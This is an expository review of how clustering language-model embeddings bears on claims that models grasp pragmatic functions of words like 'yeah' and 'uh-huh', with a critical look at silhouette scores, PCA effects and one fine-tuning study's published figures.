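# What clustering a language model's embeddings can and cannot show about its understanding of pragmatics

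## What embeddings, clusters and pragmatics are

A language model is a program that estimates which word comes next in a text, or which word fills a gap. To do this, it turns each word into a long list of numbers and revises that list in steps, according to the surrounding text. Researchers call such a list an embedding, or a vector. A computer can measure the distance between any two lists of the same length, so it can sort thousands of embeddings into groups of near neighbours without labels from people, a process called clustering.

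Some researchers have clustered the embeddings of small conversational words such as "um" and "uh-huh" and taken the groups as evidence that the model understands what speakers use these words to do, such as hesitate or show that they are listening. Pragmatics is the study of such uses of language. This inference combines several claims that need different evidence.

### How a model turns text into vectors

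The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token in a table and adds a code for the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a range of 12 to 96 layers or more. BERT, an early and widely studied model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, according to *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). A text of ten tokens therefore yields 120 vectors in BERT, one per token per layer, besides the ten starting ones. Talking about "the embedding of 'yeah'" in such a text means choosing the vector from one of the 12 layers.

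The operation that brings context into a token's vector is attention. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin use to explain it, the output for token i is a weighted sum of the vectors x_j at all tokens up to and including i:

a_i = Σ α_ij x_j, summed over j ≤ i

The weight α_ij depends on how similar x_i and x_j are. The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and rescales the results so that the weights for each token sum to 1. Real models also use learned matrices, which determine which aspects of the vectors are compared, and run several comparisons in parallel.

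In the textbook example, a chicken didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". Readers take "it" to mean the chicken in the first case and the road in the second, so a useful vector for "it" has to draw on the other words in the sentence. The same is true of "yeah". Its starting vector is identical in every transcript, apart from position, but after one layer the vectors differ because the model has added in information from different neighbouring words. Older methods such as word2vec stored one fixed vector per word, so a thousand occurrences of "yeah" would all lie on one point and could not be separated into clusters.

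The kind of model determines which neighbouring words can affect a token's vector. In a causal model, which generates text from left to right, the vector depends only on that token and earlier text. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, it also depends on later text. In the chicken sentence, "tired" or "wide" comes after "it", so a causal model's vector for "it" may partly represent both the chicken and the road.

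### One word, several functions

*Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines pragmatics as the study of how context influences the meaning of language. Context here includes the surrounding sentences, the time, the place and the social situation. For example, "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability but is usually a request. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) quotes an older definition by the linguist Gerald Gazdar, in which pragmatics is meaning minus truth conditions, that is, whatever meaning remains once one has specified what would make the sentence true.

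What "yeah" conveys often depends almost entirely on context. Suppose two people are cutting an imaginary county budget. One proposes shorter library hours, and the other agrees by answering "yeah, absolutely". Later, the first speaker gives a long explanation, and the listener says "yeah" only to signal attention, which linguists call a backchannel. The first speaker then proposes closing the fire station, and the listener answers hesitantly, "yeah... well, maybe". The pragmatic function of "yeah", or what it does in the conversation, is different in each case.

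Freeman, Levow and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating the role of 'yeah' in stance-dense conversation*, recorded pairs of people doing tasks of this sort and classified their uses of "yeah". Of 2,475 occurrences in the six most common categories, 1,856 were agreement, 139 were backchannels and 57 marked reluctance. The rest offered an opinion (111), backed up an argument (48) or took no stance (264), as in a plain answer to a factual question. Two of the findings matter for clustering such words. About half of the occurrences in the reluctance, opinion and argument categories were also labelled as agreement, so a single "yeah" can do two things at once. The reluctant ones also had higher pitch and greater intensity than any other type, which a plain transcript doesn't record. A model that receives only text has to infer reluctance from the neighbouring words, and where those are neutral,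 the distinction may not be in its input.

People who label transcripts run into the same trouble. Gibb-Reid and Diskin-Holdaway (2025), in *Yeah, but how?*, drew up a decision tree for the functions of "yeah" and had two linguists apply it to 102 occurrences from English conversations. The two linguists agreed on 51%. One, who had access to the audio, labelled 31 cases as backchannels. The other, working from the transcript, labelled 22 of those as agreement and none as backchannels. In one disputed case, a man leafing through a book says "here's Costa Blanca" and his companion says "yeah", which could mean that he agrees it is Costa Blanca or only that he is following. After discussion and a revision of the tree, the pair agreed on 95%, and a newcomer using the revised tree matched them on 81%. So people can learn the categories, but they aren't distinct enough to expect vectors to fall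 neatly into them.

An example from the same conversations shows why the direction of reading matters. A speaker recounts a dream in which her child had got a cabin bed, and her friend objects, "yeah but you haven't got a kid". The word "but" signals the objection. A bidirectional model can use it when computing the vector for "yeah", but a causal model can't, because it computes that vector only from "yeah" and the words before it.

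### Finding groups and scoring them

The most common clustering method is k-means. The researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k provisional centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of the squared distances between vectors and their centres. Every vector ends up in exactly one group, although a "yeah" may express both reluctance and agreement. K-means also returns k groups even if the vectors are spread evenly, with no separate groups among them.

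Researchers therefore want some measure of how distinct the groups are, and many use the silhouette score. For a single point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, five points on a line might form two clusters, one containing 1, 2 and 3 and the other containing 7 and 9. The point at 3 is at distances 2 and 1 from the others in its cluster, so a = 1.5. It is at distances 4 and 6 from the points in the other cluster, so b = 5. Its score is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. If the algorithm had grouped the point at 3 with 7 and 9 instead, the values of a and b would be swapped and the score would be −0.7. A score near 0 means that the point is about as close to the neighbouring cluster as to its own. The score of the whole clustering is the average over all points.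 The formula doesn't take meaning into account, so groups that reflect the speaker or the word's position in the sentence can score as well as groups that reflect function.

Researchers also use three other tools alongside clustering. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces vectors to the few directions along which they vary most. t-SNE plots the vectors in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled vectors to predict a property, such as whether an utterance is a backchannel.

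### Where the inference began

Researchers inferred categories from clusters before today's language models existed. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) used cluster analysis to find out what a small network had encoded about strings from an artificial grammar. Elman, who had devised the simple recurrent network, gave the demonstration closest to present-day studies of words in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990).

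Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate". Each word was coded as a string of 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 in a different position for each word. This coding made "woman" no more similar to "man" than to "smash". The network was trained only to predict the next word. At each step it received the current word and a copy of its previous internal state, so its new state, a vector of 150 numbers, reflected both the word and the words before it. After six passes through the text, Elman froze the network, averaged the states for each word over all its occurrences, and clustered the 29 averages with a method that builds a tree by joining similar items.

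The tree split into verbs and nouns. Verbs divided according to whether they take an object, nouns into animate and inanimate, and animate nouns into humans and animals. Nobody had given the network these categories. Its internal states came to reflect them because words of the same class tend to appear in similar contexts, which made the categories useful for prediction.

Elman's paper also includes an equally important warning from Tony Plate, that averaging might produce such groups even in a network that had learned nothing. The internal state depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns and verbs follow different words, so the averages for nouns would resemble one another even without learning. Elman responded by clustering all of the roughly 27,000 individual states, which produced the same tree, with no occurrence on the wrong word's branch. This addresses the concern about averaging,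 though clustering the states of an untrained copy would have tested Plate's point more directly. In a further experiment, Elman replaced "man" throughout with an invented word, "zog", and without any further training "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had evidently generalised, but since "zog" had not appeared in its training, the context alone must have determined the word's position.

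The groups within a single word were simpler, reflecting position and preceding context. Occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly clustered together, and so did those at the end, which were also grouped by the words before them. This is the closest the paper comes to a study of "yeah". Later work has applied the one-word design to much larger models. The tool in *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks* fetches 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that contain a chosen word, runs them through BERT and collects the word's vector at every layer.

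In principle, the same reasoning extends from nouns and verbs to pragmatic functions. The other speaker usually carries on after a backchannel but is likely to object after a reluctant "yeah", so distinguishing the two can help a model predict dialogue. Gvoždiak attributes to the philosopher Reto Gubelmann the more general view that the norms of language use leave traces in the training text that a model can learn. Experiments are needed to show whether a given model has learned them, and in what form.

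### Four things "the model understands" can mean

Suppose a researcher clusters several thousand occurrences of "yeah" and finds most of the backchannels in one group. The conclusion "the model understands backchannels" could then mean any of four things.

- Presence: the vectors for backchannels differ in some systematic way from those for other uses.
- Prominence: the difference is large enough, next to everything else that varies, for the vectors to form groups along it.
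- Use: the model's output depends on the difference, so that altering it in the vector would alter what the model predicts or writes.
- Competence: the model behaves appropriately. Midway through an explanation, it treats a "yeah" as a sign to go on and does not mistake it for consent to a plan.

Clustering directly tests whether differences in pragmatic function are prominent in the embeddings, that is, large compared with differences such as topic or position. If the groups really follow function, the embeddings must also contain information about it. But the groups may follow something that merely accompanies function, such as standing alone in a turn. If clustering finds no groups that match function, the embeddings may still contain that information, because a difference can be perfectly regular but too small to shape the clusters.

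Clustering does not show whether a model uses the information in its internal states, because use concerns the step from those states to the output. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) classes clustering with probing, as methods that relate a model's input to its internal states. Elman's network is a helpful example because it was so small. Its output units received input only from the internal state, so the network certainly used that state. Its predictions were close to the true probabilities of the next word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.916 (1 would mean the same proportions). That is decent evidence of competence at the task, but it came from comparing outputs with the text, separately from the clustering. The clustering tree could not show whether the predictions relied on the split between nouns and verbs or on finer details of each state.

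Even a full answer on all four counts would leave the main question open for some philosophers, because they tie speech acts (things one does by speaking, such as asserting or promising) to agency or commitment. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an entity can assert something only if others can sanction it. Even suitably fine-tuned language models fail that condition, whatever patterns their vectors contain. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, says that either chatbots do not really speak or we must broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues from the premise that the models cannot learn causal relations, which is at least partly an empirical matter. On the other side, Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, argue that artificial speakers can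 perform speech acts under certain conditions. Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, describes defenders who appeal to what the models can functionally do, but objects that both camps conflate meaning with agency. For anyone who accepts functional criteria, evidence about use and competence bears directly on whether the models perform speech acts. Much of the dispute, however, concerns whether a machine can itself agree to something, while a study that clusters "yeah" in transcripts of human conversation tests only whether the model's vectors reflect what a human speaker was doing.

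## What clustering has recovered about words and syntax

Parts of speech are a convenient test for clustering because linguists have labelled large collections of text with them and mostly agree on what is a noun and what is a verb. Elman's network, which had a vocabulary of 29 words, separated nouns from verbs. In a model trained on ordinary text, such as BERT, the vectors also vary with spelling, topic and the rest of the sentence, and any of these could determine the groups instead of part of speech.

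### What the clusters in BERT have in common

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, ran 250,000 news sentences through BERT and grouped about 210,000 word vectors from each layer into 1,000 clusters. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with each vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters. They chose 1,000 as a compromise between a few huge clusters and many tiny ones, because the silhouette score did not reliably indicate the best number.

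They then compared the last layer's clusters with existing linguistic categories and counted a match when at least 90% of the words in a cluster carried the same label. About 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, such as plural noun. That share rose to 50% when they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes. Capitalisation came next, at 23%. Categories that depend on a word's place in a phrase matched far fewer clusters.

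Three annotators examined 279 of the clusters and judged 243 (87%) meaningful, though a cluster qualified if they could name anything its words had in common. Of their 174 labels, 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax. For instance, BERT's vectors for decimal numbers formed separate clusters for percentages and sums of money, whereas a standard part-of-speech tagger would label them all cardinal numbers. Another cluster grouped "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper" and "Maid", even where nothing in the sentence indicated anyone's sex. That grouping probably reflects associations in BERT's training text, and a cluster that seems to reflect what a particular speaker meant may have the same source.

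Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, extended the method to seven models. The share of clusters that matched at least one human category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R, a multilingual model. Much of XLM-R's lead came from spelling, because multilingual models cut words into smaller pieces and words that share a piece tend to cluster together. A higher share therefore needn't mean a better grasp of grammar. XLNet outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tests, even though fewer of its clusters matched a human category.

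| Category | BERT's last layer (Dalvi and colleagues) | Seven models, average over layers (Sajjad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 30% | up to about 25% |
| Capitalisation | 23% | 7–11% |
| Semantic tag, such as "geopolitical entity" | 10% | up to 16% |
| Which phrases the word combines with | 8.7% | up to 14% |
| Place in a phrase, such as "starts a noun phrase" | 6.3% | up to 7% |
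| Meaning group in the WordNet dictionary | 3.9% | 11–21% |
| Shared letter sequence | 2% | up to 48% |

Many clusters without a match combined several categories. One contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with related meanings, so it was too mixed to match any single verb tag and too narrow to match the whole "verb" category.

Neither study provides much evidence about conversational words. Dalvi and colleagues removed closed-class words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, and any word that occurred more than ten times. Sajjad and colleagues kept at most ten occurrences of each word. The word "yeah" could hardly have formed its own clusters under either rule. The clusters may also be specific to one model. *Beyond Linear Concepts*, a 2026 study that clusters by density, reports strong agreement between Qwen models of different sizes but only weak agreement between model families.

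### How much depends on transforming the vectors

Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-Free Probing of Syntax*, argue that raw embeddings have too many dimensions for k-means to work well. They first train an autoencoder, a network that squeezes each vector into a short list of numbers z and then tries to rebuild the original from it. K-means supplies starting centres μ among the short vectors. The method then gives vector i a degree of membership in each cluster j, which falls with distance from the centre:

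q_ij = (1 + ‖z_i − μ_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k (1 + ‖z_i − μ_k‖²)⁻¹

Next, the method computes a sharper target, p_ij, by squaring the memberships, dividing each by its cluster's size and rescaling them to sum to 1 again. With two clusters of equal size, memberships of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.94 and 0.06. Training adjusts both the short vectors and the centres to move q towards p, and the procedure repeats. The researchers had to keep the rebuilding task during training, because without it all the points easily collapsed into one cluster.

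They tested this with multilingual BERT on about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, using 45 part-of-speech tags. For their main measure, many-to-one accuracy, they gave each cluster the most common tag among its words and calculated the percentage of words tagged correctly. Plain k-means scored 72.4%, the autoencoder followed by k-means 75.3%, and the full method 77.6%. Adding information about word endings raised the full method's score to 79.5%.

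So the learned transformation added about five points. Plain k-means already scored well above Brown clustering, an older method that reaches 65.6% without a neural language model, which suggests that most of the agreement with the tags was available in the raw vectors. The training also pulls points towards the initial k-means centres, so it is partly responsible for any tight clusters that result. A high silhouette score after training would therefore be weak evidence that the original embeddings were well clustered.

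On a simpler set of 12 tags in ten languages, clusters learned from English alone averaged 73.9%, against 75.7% for clusters learned separately in each language, so the groups did not depend only on English spelling. The method also scored 79.6% at labelling phrases as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on. In all these tests, however, the researchers supplied the correct number of categories, and in the phrase test they also supplied the correct start and end of each phrase.

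Fine-tuning the model changes the vectors more directly. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared clustering algorithms on a BERT that they had first trained to predict part-of-speech tags. With 245,000 words, 60.2% of the k-means clusters matched a tag, against 47.8% for agglomerative clustering. K-means also needed only about 14 gigabytes of memory, against 450, so it could handle all 906,000 words, and 68.3% of its clusters then matched. These results help in choosing an algorithm but are weak evidence of what BERT learns without such training, since the tags had shaped the vectors. In Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on the tags, 27.5% of the clusters matched. The two models differ in other ways too, but the same researchers found many more matches in the upper layers of the tuned BERT than in those of the original.

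More recent studies have kept the basic design. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies k-means to models of programming code, where a parser can supply exact syntactic labels. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, replace the clustering algorithm with a learned list of typical vectors, which takes about as much computation as k-means. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) looks for clusters in a subspace chosen by linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels to find the directions in which the categories differ most. The resulting clusters are therefore closer to a probe's output than to groups found without labels.

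### Combining clusters with labels

Plain clustering tends to follow whatever varies most, often word form. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, tried to direct it towards a chosen topic without revealing the categories. They trained a probe on a yes/no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity, and gave it 32 unnamed subclasses with which to reach the answer:

P(yes | x) = σ(log Σ_i exp(w_i · x))

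Here x is the phrase's vector, w_i is a list of learned weights for subclass i, and σ turns the total into a probability. The answer is "yes" if the phrase fits at least one subclass well. Two other training terms reward the probe for using many subclasses and for assigning each phrase clearly to one. The probe is trained without labels such as "person" or "date", so if a subclass contains mostly people, the division must have been easy to find in the vectors.

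The researchers scored the subclasses with a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when groups are both pure and complete. For entities, BERT and an older model, ELMo, both reached 0.50, while BERT's starting vectors, which don't depend on context, reached 0.26. ELMo's subclasses picked out people well (0.81), and BERT's picked out dates (0.70). Neither model's subclasses captured events or laws. Both models' subclasses separated small numbers from large ones at about seven and grouped the small ones with words like "first".

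A probe trained on the entity labels scored 0.87 on BERT. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, the scores were 0.84 with labels and 0.19 without, a much wider gap. In the previous section's terms, these relations are present in BERT's vectors but not prominent, even when the yes/no question is about grammatical relations. Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity and low power, which means that a match is strong evidence and a failure is weak evidence.

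*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) uses labels from the start to examine how the labelled points lie in space. Each point begins as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the closest two clusters with the same label, unless the merged region would overlap a cluster with a different label, and stops when no merge is possible. If each label ends up as a single cluster, flat boundaries can separate the labels. With 17 part-of-speech tags, the embeddings from four of the five models formed exactly 17 clusters. RoBERTa-large's formed 1,487, yet a linear classifier still labelled 99.97% of its training words correctly, so a few awkwardly placed words may have blocked many merges.

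After BERT was fine-tuned on the tags, the smallest distance between any two of these clusters grew from 0.30 to 0.77, and the accuracy of the best classifier rose from 93.6% to 96.0%.

This method can mislead, however, when applied to a few hundred examples of "yeah". In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 769 points into any two groups, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. Five hundred examples with random labels would then look perfectly separated.

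A category that is easy to recover may still be spread across several of the model's features. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses each vector as a few active features out of a possible 131,072. Probes could recover parts of speech from these features in LLaMA-3-8B, but each part of speech relied on a group of features, and related parts of speech shared some of them.

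### Why pragmatic function is a harder target

Most words belong mainly to one part of speech, so clusters that only group similar words will partly match part-of-speech tags. A study of "yeah" doesn't have this advantage, because every example is the same word. The closest grammatical comparison is a word such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, examined 78 words used as both nouns and verbs, along with 49 nouns used as both subject and object, in six models. The word itself accounted for 19–38% of the variation among vectors, its class (noun or verb, subject or object) for 1–3%, and effects specific to a word in a given class, such as "walk" as a verb, for another 2–8%. The remaining 56–72% came from the particular context. Among occurrences of a single word, context therefore accounts for at least five times as much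 variation as the two class effects combined, so k-means is unlikely to divide them by class. Yet after the researchers removed the noun–verb direction shared across words, a probe could still distinguish a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90–94% accuracy in the largest models, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model also does not need such groups to handle grammar. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) compares two small networks that learned a grammar with 19 words. One grouped its word vectors tightly by category and the other hardly did, but they scored 1.000 and 0.989 for valid parses of new sentences.

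Clustering sometimes separates the uses of a word. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), different facets of "trump" appear in different clusters. Nearby words in the sentence can usually settle what a writer means by "trump" or "walk". The evidence for what a speaker means by "yeah" is often in the previous speaker's turn or in what happens next. If a researcher feeds each turn to the model separately, every turn consisting only of "yeah" produces the same vector, whether the speaker was agreeing or just listening.

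The scores are also harder to interpret, because a single "yeah" can have two functions and because some functions are much more common than others. In the conversations that Freeman and colleagues recorded, agreement made up 75% of the uses of "yeah". Putting every "yeah" in a single group would therefore give a many-to-one accuracy of 75%, about the same as the autoencoder achieved on 45 parts of speech. Measures that correct for chance, such as the adjusted Rand index, avoid this problem.

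Finally, the labels are more open to dispute. Zhou and Srikumar found this problem with prepositions and possessives, whose roles depend on the relation between two things. In "our new mobile number", the annotators had given "our" a general label for relations between a whole and its attributes, but BERT's vector for the word lay near examples of ownership. The guidelines reserve the ownership label for things that people can give away and that have monetary value, which arguably includes a phone number. The best classifier reached 77.5% on these roles and 93.6% on parts of speech, though it had to choose among 46 roles and 17 parts of speech. Linguists disagree at least as readily about how to label "yeah", so a cluster that doesn't match one linguist's labels may still match another's.

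## A clustering study of "uh-huh" and "um" in four models

The clustering studies of syntax either removed words like "yeah" or kept only a few occurrences of each. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, clustered only such words. They took one expression at a time, such as every "uh-huh" in a large set of conversations, and measured how well its vectors separated into groups before and after fine-tuning a model on transcripts of speech. The scores mostly rose, and they concluded that fine-tuning helps models distinguish different uses of these expressions. Their appendix lists the score and number of clusters for every expression, so readers can check how far the conclusion depends on the choice of method.

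### How the vectors became scores

The English conversations came from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls, and MapTask, in which one person guides another along a route on a map. The Japanese ones came from the BTSJ corpus of natural conversation. There were about 150,000 utterances in each language, and the researchers analysed the 15 most common backchannels and fillers in each. In English, "uh" made up 25% of the roughly 128,000 occurrences, "yeah" 17%, "uh-huh" 13% and "um" 5%. The rarest of the 15, "of course", made up 0.6%.

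Some of the expressions also have ordinary meanings, such as "right" in "turn right". The researchers noticed that the conversational uses usually open an utterance and are followed by a comma or another such expression, and they put special markers on those uses to distinguish them from the ordinary ones. Position therefore already helped determine which occurrences of "right" and "well" were included in the study.

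The researchers used four kinds of model. BERT is bidirectional, while GPT-2, LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B are causal. LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3 are much larger than the other two, with about 8 billion parameters each and vectors of 4,096 dimensions, compared with 768 for the English GPT-2. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to restore backchannels and fillers they had hidden, and the causal models to predict each next token of the transcript. They also trained a second version of GPT-2 to predict where one speaker would stop and the other would begin, on the grounds that backchannels and fillers help people manage turns.

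To extract the vectors, they gave each model one of three inputs:

- no context: only the utterance that contains the expression
- one context: that utterance plus the ones immediately before and after it
- full context: that utterance plus everything said earlier in the conversation, which was possible only for LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3 because the other models accept much shorter inputs

The utterance that came afterwards could affect only BERT's vectors, since the other models are causal.

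The researchers took the expression's vector from the last layer, averaging the token vectors when the expression covered several tokens. They rescaled the dimensions to a common spread, reduced them to 100 with PCA, and ran k-means with every k from 2 to 15. For each expression they kept the k with the highest silhouette score. They also report the scores without PCA. A model's overall score is the unweighted average over the 15 expressions, so "of course", with about 750 occurrences, counts as much as "uh", with about 31,000.

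They fine-tuned the models on 80% of the conversations but calculated the scores on the full set. Most of the vectors therefore come from text used in fine-tuning, and the scores may be higher than they would be on new conversations.

### The evidence that the models learned something

After PCA, fine-tuning raised the average silhouette score in every comparison. Each cell below gives the average before and after.

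| Model and training task | English, no context | English, one context | Japanese, no context | Japanese, one context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, next token | 0.424 → 0.575 | 0.182 → 0.295 | 0.256 → 0.445 | 0.177 → 0.343 |
| Qwen-3, next token | 0.222 → 0.326 | 0.155 → 0.276 | 0.165 → 0.450 | 0.152 → 0.260 |
| GPT-2, next token | 0.245 → 0.324 | 0.148 → 0.306 | 0.156 → 0.296 | 0.099 → 0.273 |
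| GPT-2, change of speaker | 0.245 → 0.263 | 0.148 → 0.196 | 0.156 → 0.283 | 0.099 → 0.251 |
| BERT, hidden expressions | 0.141 → 0.233 | 0.120 → 0.178 | 0.210 → 0.383 | 0.196 → 0.423 |

The full-context averages also rose, though in Japanese only from 0.330 to 0.344 for LLaMA-3 and from 0.169 to 0.178 for Qwen-3. Because the rise was consistent across two languages and four kinds of model, it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, and fine-tuning clearly changed the vectors.

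Two sets of published figures look like copying errors, and readers should disregard them. In English, the 15 scores for GPT-2 without fine-tuning, context or PCA are identical, to three decimal places, to the corresponding LLaMA-3 scores after PCA. In a separate summary with margins of error, BERT's English one-context entry has the same value and margins as its Japanese no-context entry. A smaller discrepancy affects LLaMA-3's English average, which is published as 0.424, although the 15 scores listed above it average 0.412 and the summary with margins gives 0.450 for the same condition. Using 0.412 or 0.450 instead would not change the direction of any comparison below.

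The second kind of evidence is dialogue that the models wrote. Wang and colleagues gave each causal model two turns of a conversation and had it write a continuation as long as the real one. After fine-tuning, backchannels and fillers rose from 4.29% to 18.61% of the words in LLaMA-3's English text, and the number of different types rose from 73 to 83. The model's perplexity on the backchannels and fillers it wrote fell from 198 to 5.3, which means their typical probability rose from about 0.5% to 19%. The continuations also became slightly more similar to what the person had really said, rising from 78.7% to 80.0% on one standard measure.

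This is direct evidence about behaviour. But a model trained to predict transcripts full of "uh" and "yeah" will write more of them. The published results don't include the rate in the human continuations, so it's hard to tell whether 18.61% is about right or far too high. Part of the improvement probably also comes from learning what a transcript looks like. In one example, the original LLaMA-3 continued a chat about an election with a short essay on the phrase "lesser of two evils", and in another it mostly repeated the word "one".

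The researchers' examples are better evidence about function than the totals are. In one, the fine-tuned LLaMA-3 has a speaker reminisce about camping trips and then has the listener say "uh-huh", where a person might say it. In a less persuasive example, the fine-tuned model writes an utterance with no backchannel or filler. The researchers credit it with knowing when to leave them out, but the original model used none there either. The researchers plan to have native speakers judge the dialogues, which would be a better test.

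Tighter clusters also don't correspond very well to more frequent use of the expressions. The largest rise in silhouette score in the table is Qwen-3's in Japanese without context, from 0.165 to 0.450. Yet backchannels and fillers rose only from 0.27% to 0.54% of the characters in Qwen-3's Japanese text, while LLaMA-3, whose silhouette score rose less, went from 0.31% to 7.57%.

### More context, lower scores

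Including the neighbouring utterances lowered the average in all eight comparisons before fine-tuning and in nine of the ten after it. The exception was the fine-tuned Japanese BERT, whose average rose from 0.383 to 0.423. One sentence in the appendix describes the opposite effect for models without fine-tuning, but the averages and the main text both show a decrease.

Adding the neighbouring utterances lowered LLaMA-3's score in English from 0.424 to 0.182 before fine-tuning and from 0.575 to 0.295 after it. Both drops are larger than any gain the model made from fine-tuning in English, so the fine-tuned model scored lower with the neighbouring utterances than the original model did without them.

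Pragmatic function often depends on what the other speaker has just said, so this result suggests that the silhouette score may not measure how well a model captures it. Wang and colleagues suggest that context "dilutes" the vectors, because the model mixes in information from the surrounding words. Repetition is another possible reason. Without context, all the turns that consist only of "yeah" have the same vector, so they form a perfectly tight group.

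Studies that score models on a task suggest, unlike the clustering study, that context matters. In *Joint Learning of Context and Feedback Embeddings in Spoken Dialogue*, Qian and Skantze (2024) used contrastive learning to train a model to place a stretch of conversation close to the short response that followed it and far from other responses. The model then outperformed people at ranking candidate responses by how well they fitted the conversation. It used only the last four seconds of the previous turn. A follow-up, *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), instead encodes the preceding conversation with a fine-tuned language model, and finds that fine-tuning substantially improves this encoding and that context length matters.

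The follow-up uses the model's internal state just before the backchannel, whereas Wang and colleagues use the vector of the backchannel itself, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, they suggest that a lower silhouette score may not mean a worse representation. Wang and colleagues considered contrastive learning for their own study but decided against it, mainly because of the computation needed to cover more than 80 types of expression.

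### Opposite results with and without PCA

Fine-tuning always helped after PCA, but not in the original dimensions. For Qwen-3 in English with one context, fine-tuning raised the average from 0.155 to 0.276 in 100 dimensions but lowered it from 0.304 to 0.247 in the original 4,096. The same reversal appears in all four of Qwen-3's comparisons with context, two in each language. GPT-2's English one-context average also fell in the original dimensions, from 0.422 to 0.418 with next-token training and to 0.278 with training on changes of speaker. Leaving out the two comparisons that the copying error affects, fine-tuning lowered the score in the original dimensions in 6 of 22.

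The researchers say they used PCA to reduce computation. Someone with more computing power might have skipped it, and would then have reported that fine-tuning made Qwen-3's clusters worse whenever the model had context.

The gap can be very large for single expressions. After fine-tuning, and without context, Qwen-3's vectors for "well" scored 0.847 in the original dimensions, which would normally suggest two very distinct groups, but 0.236 after PCA. The score for the Japanese "nanka" fell from 0.792 to 0.153. The occurrences are the same in each case, so the difference must come from the rescaling and projection, which change how much each dimension contributes to the distances. Researchers therefore need to state the space in which they calculated a silhouette score, and comparing scores from studies that used different spaces may be meaningless.

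### Layers, models and training tasks

All the scores so far come from the last layer. Wang and colleagues also tested a few earlier layers, such as 8, 16 and 24 of LLaMA-3's 32. Before fine-tuning, shallow layers generally scored higher than deep ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign that shallow layers represent backchannels and fillers better. Context could also explain the difference again, if vectors in shallow layers contain less information from the surrounding words. After fine-tuning, this pattern no longer held in several models, including LLaMA-3, whose deeper layers improved. The researchers consider these layer comparisons preliminary.

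The choice of model made a large difference in English without context. LLaMA-3 scored highest, both before fine-tuning (0.424) and after (0.575), and BERT scored lowest (0.141 and 0.233). With one context, the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned LLaMA-3 in English (0.306 against 0.295), and the fine-tuned BERT scored well above every other model in Japanese (0.423). It is hard to tell from these figures which model represents backchannels best.

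The study also includes a probe, which gives yet another order. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict dialogue acts in MapTask, to check that fine-tuning hadn't damaged the models' general abilities. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, such as asking a question, making a statement or acknowledging what the other person said.

| Model | Silhouette before → after (English, no context, PCA) | Dialogue-act accuracy before → after |
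|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 0.424 → 0.575 | 45.4% → 51.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.245 → 0.324 | 56.6% → 55.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.222 → 0.326 | 45.3% → 42.9% |
| BERT | 0.141 → 0.233 | 59.0% → 58.5% |

BERT had the lowest silhouette score and the highest probe accuracy on dialogue acts. Fine-tuning made the clusters tighter in all four models, as measured by silhouette score, but lowered probe accuracy in three of them.

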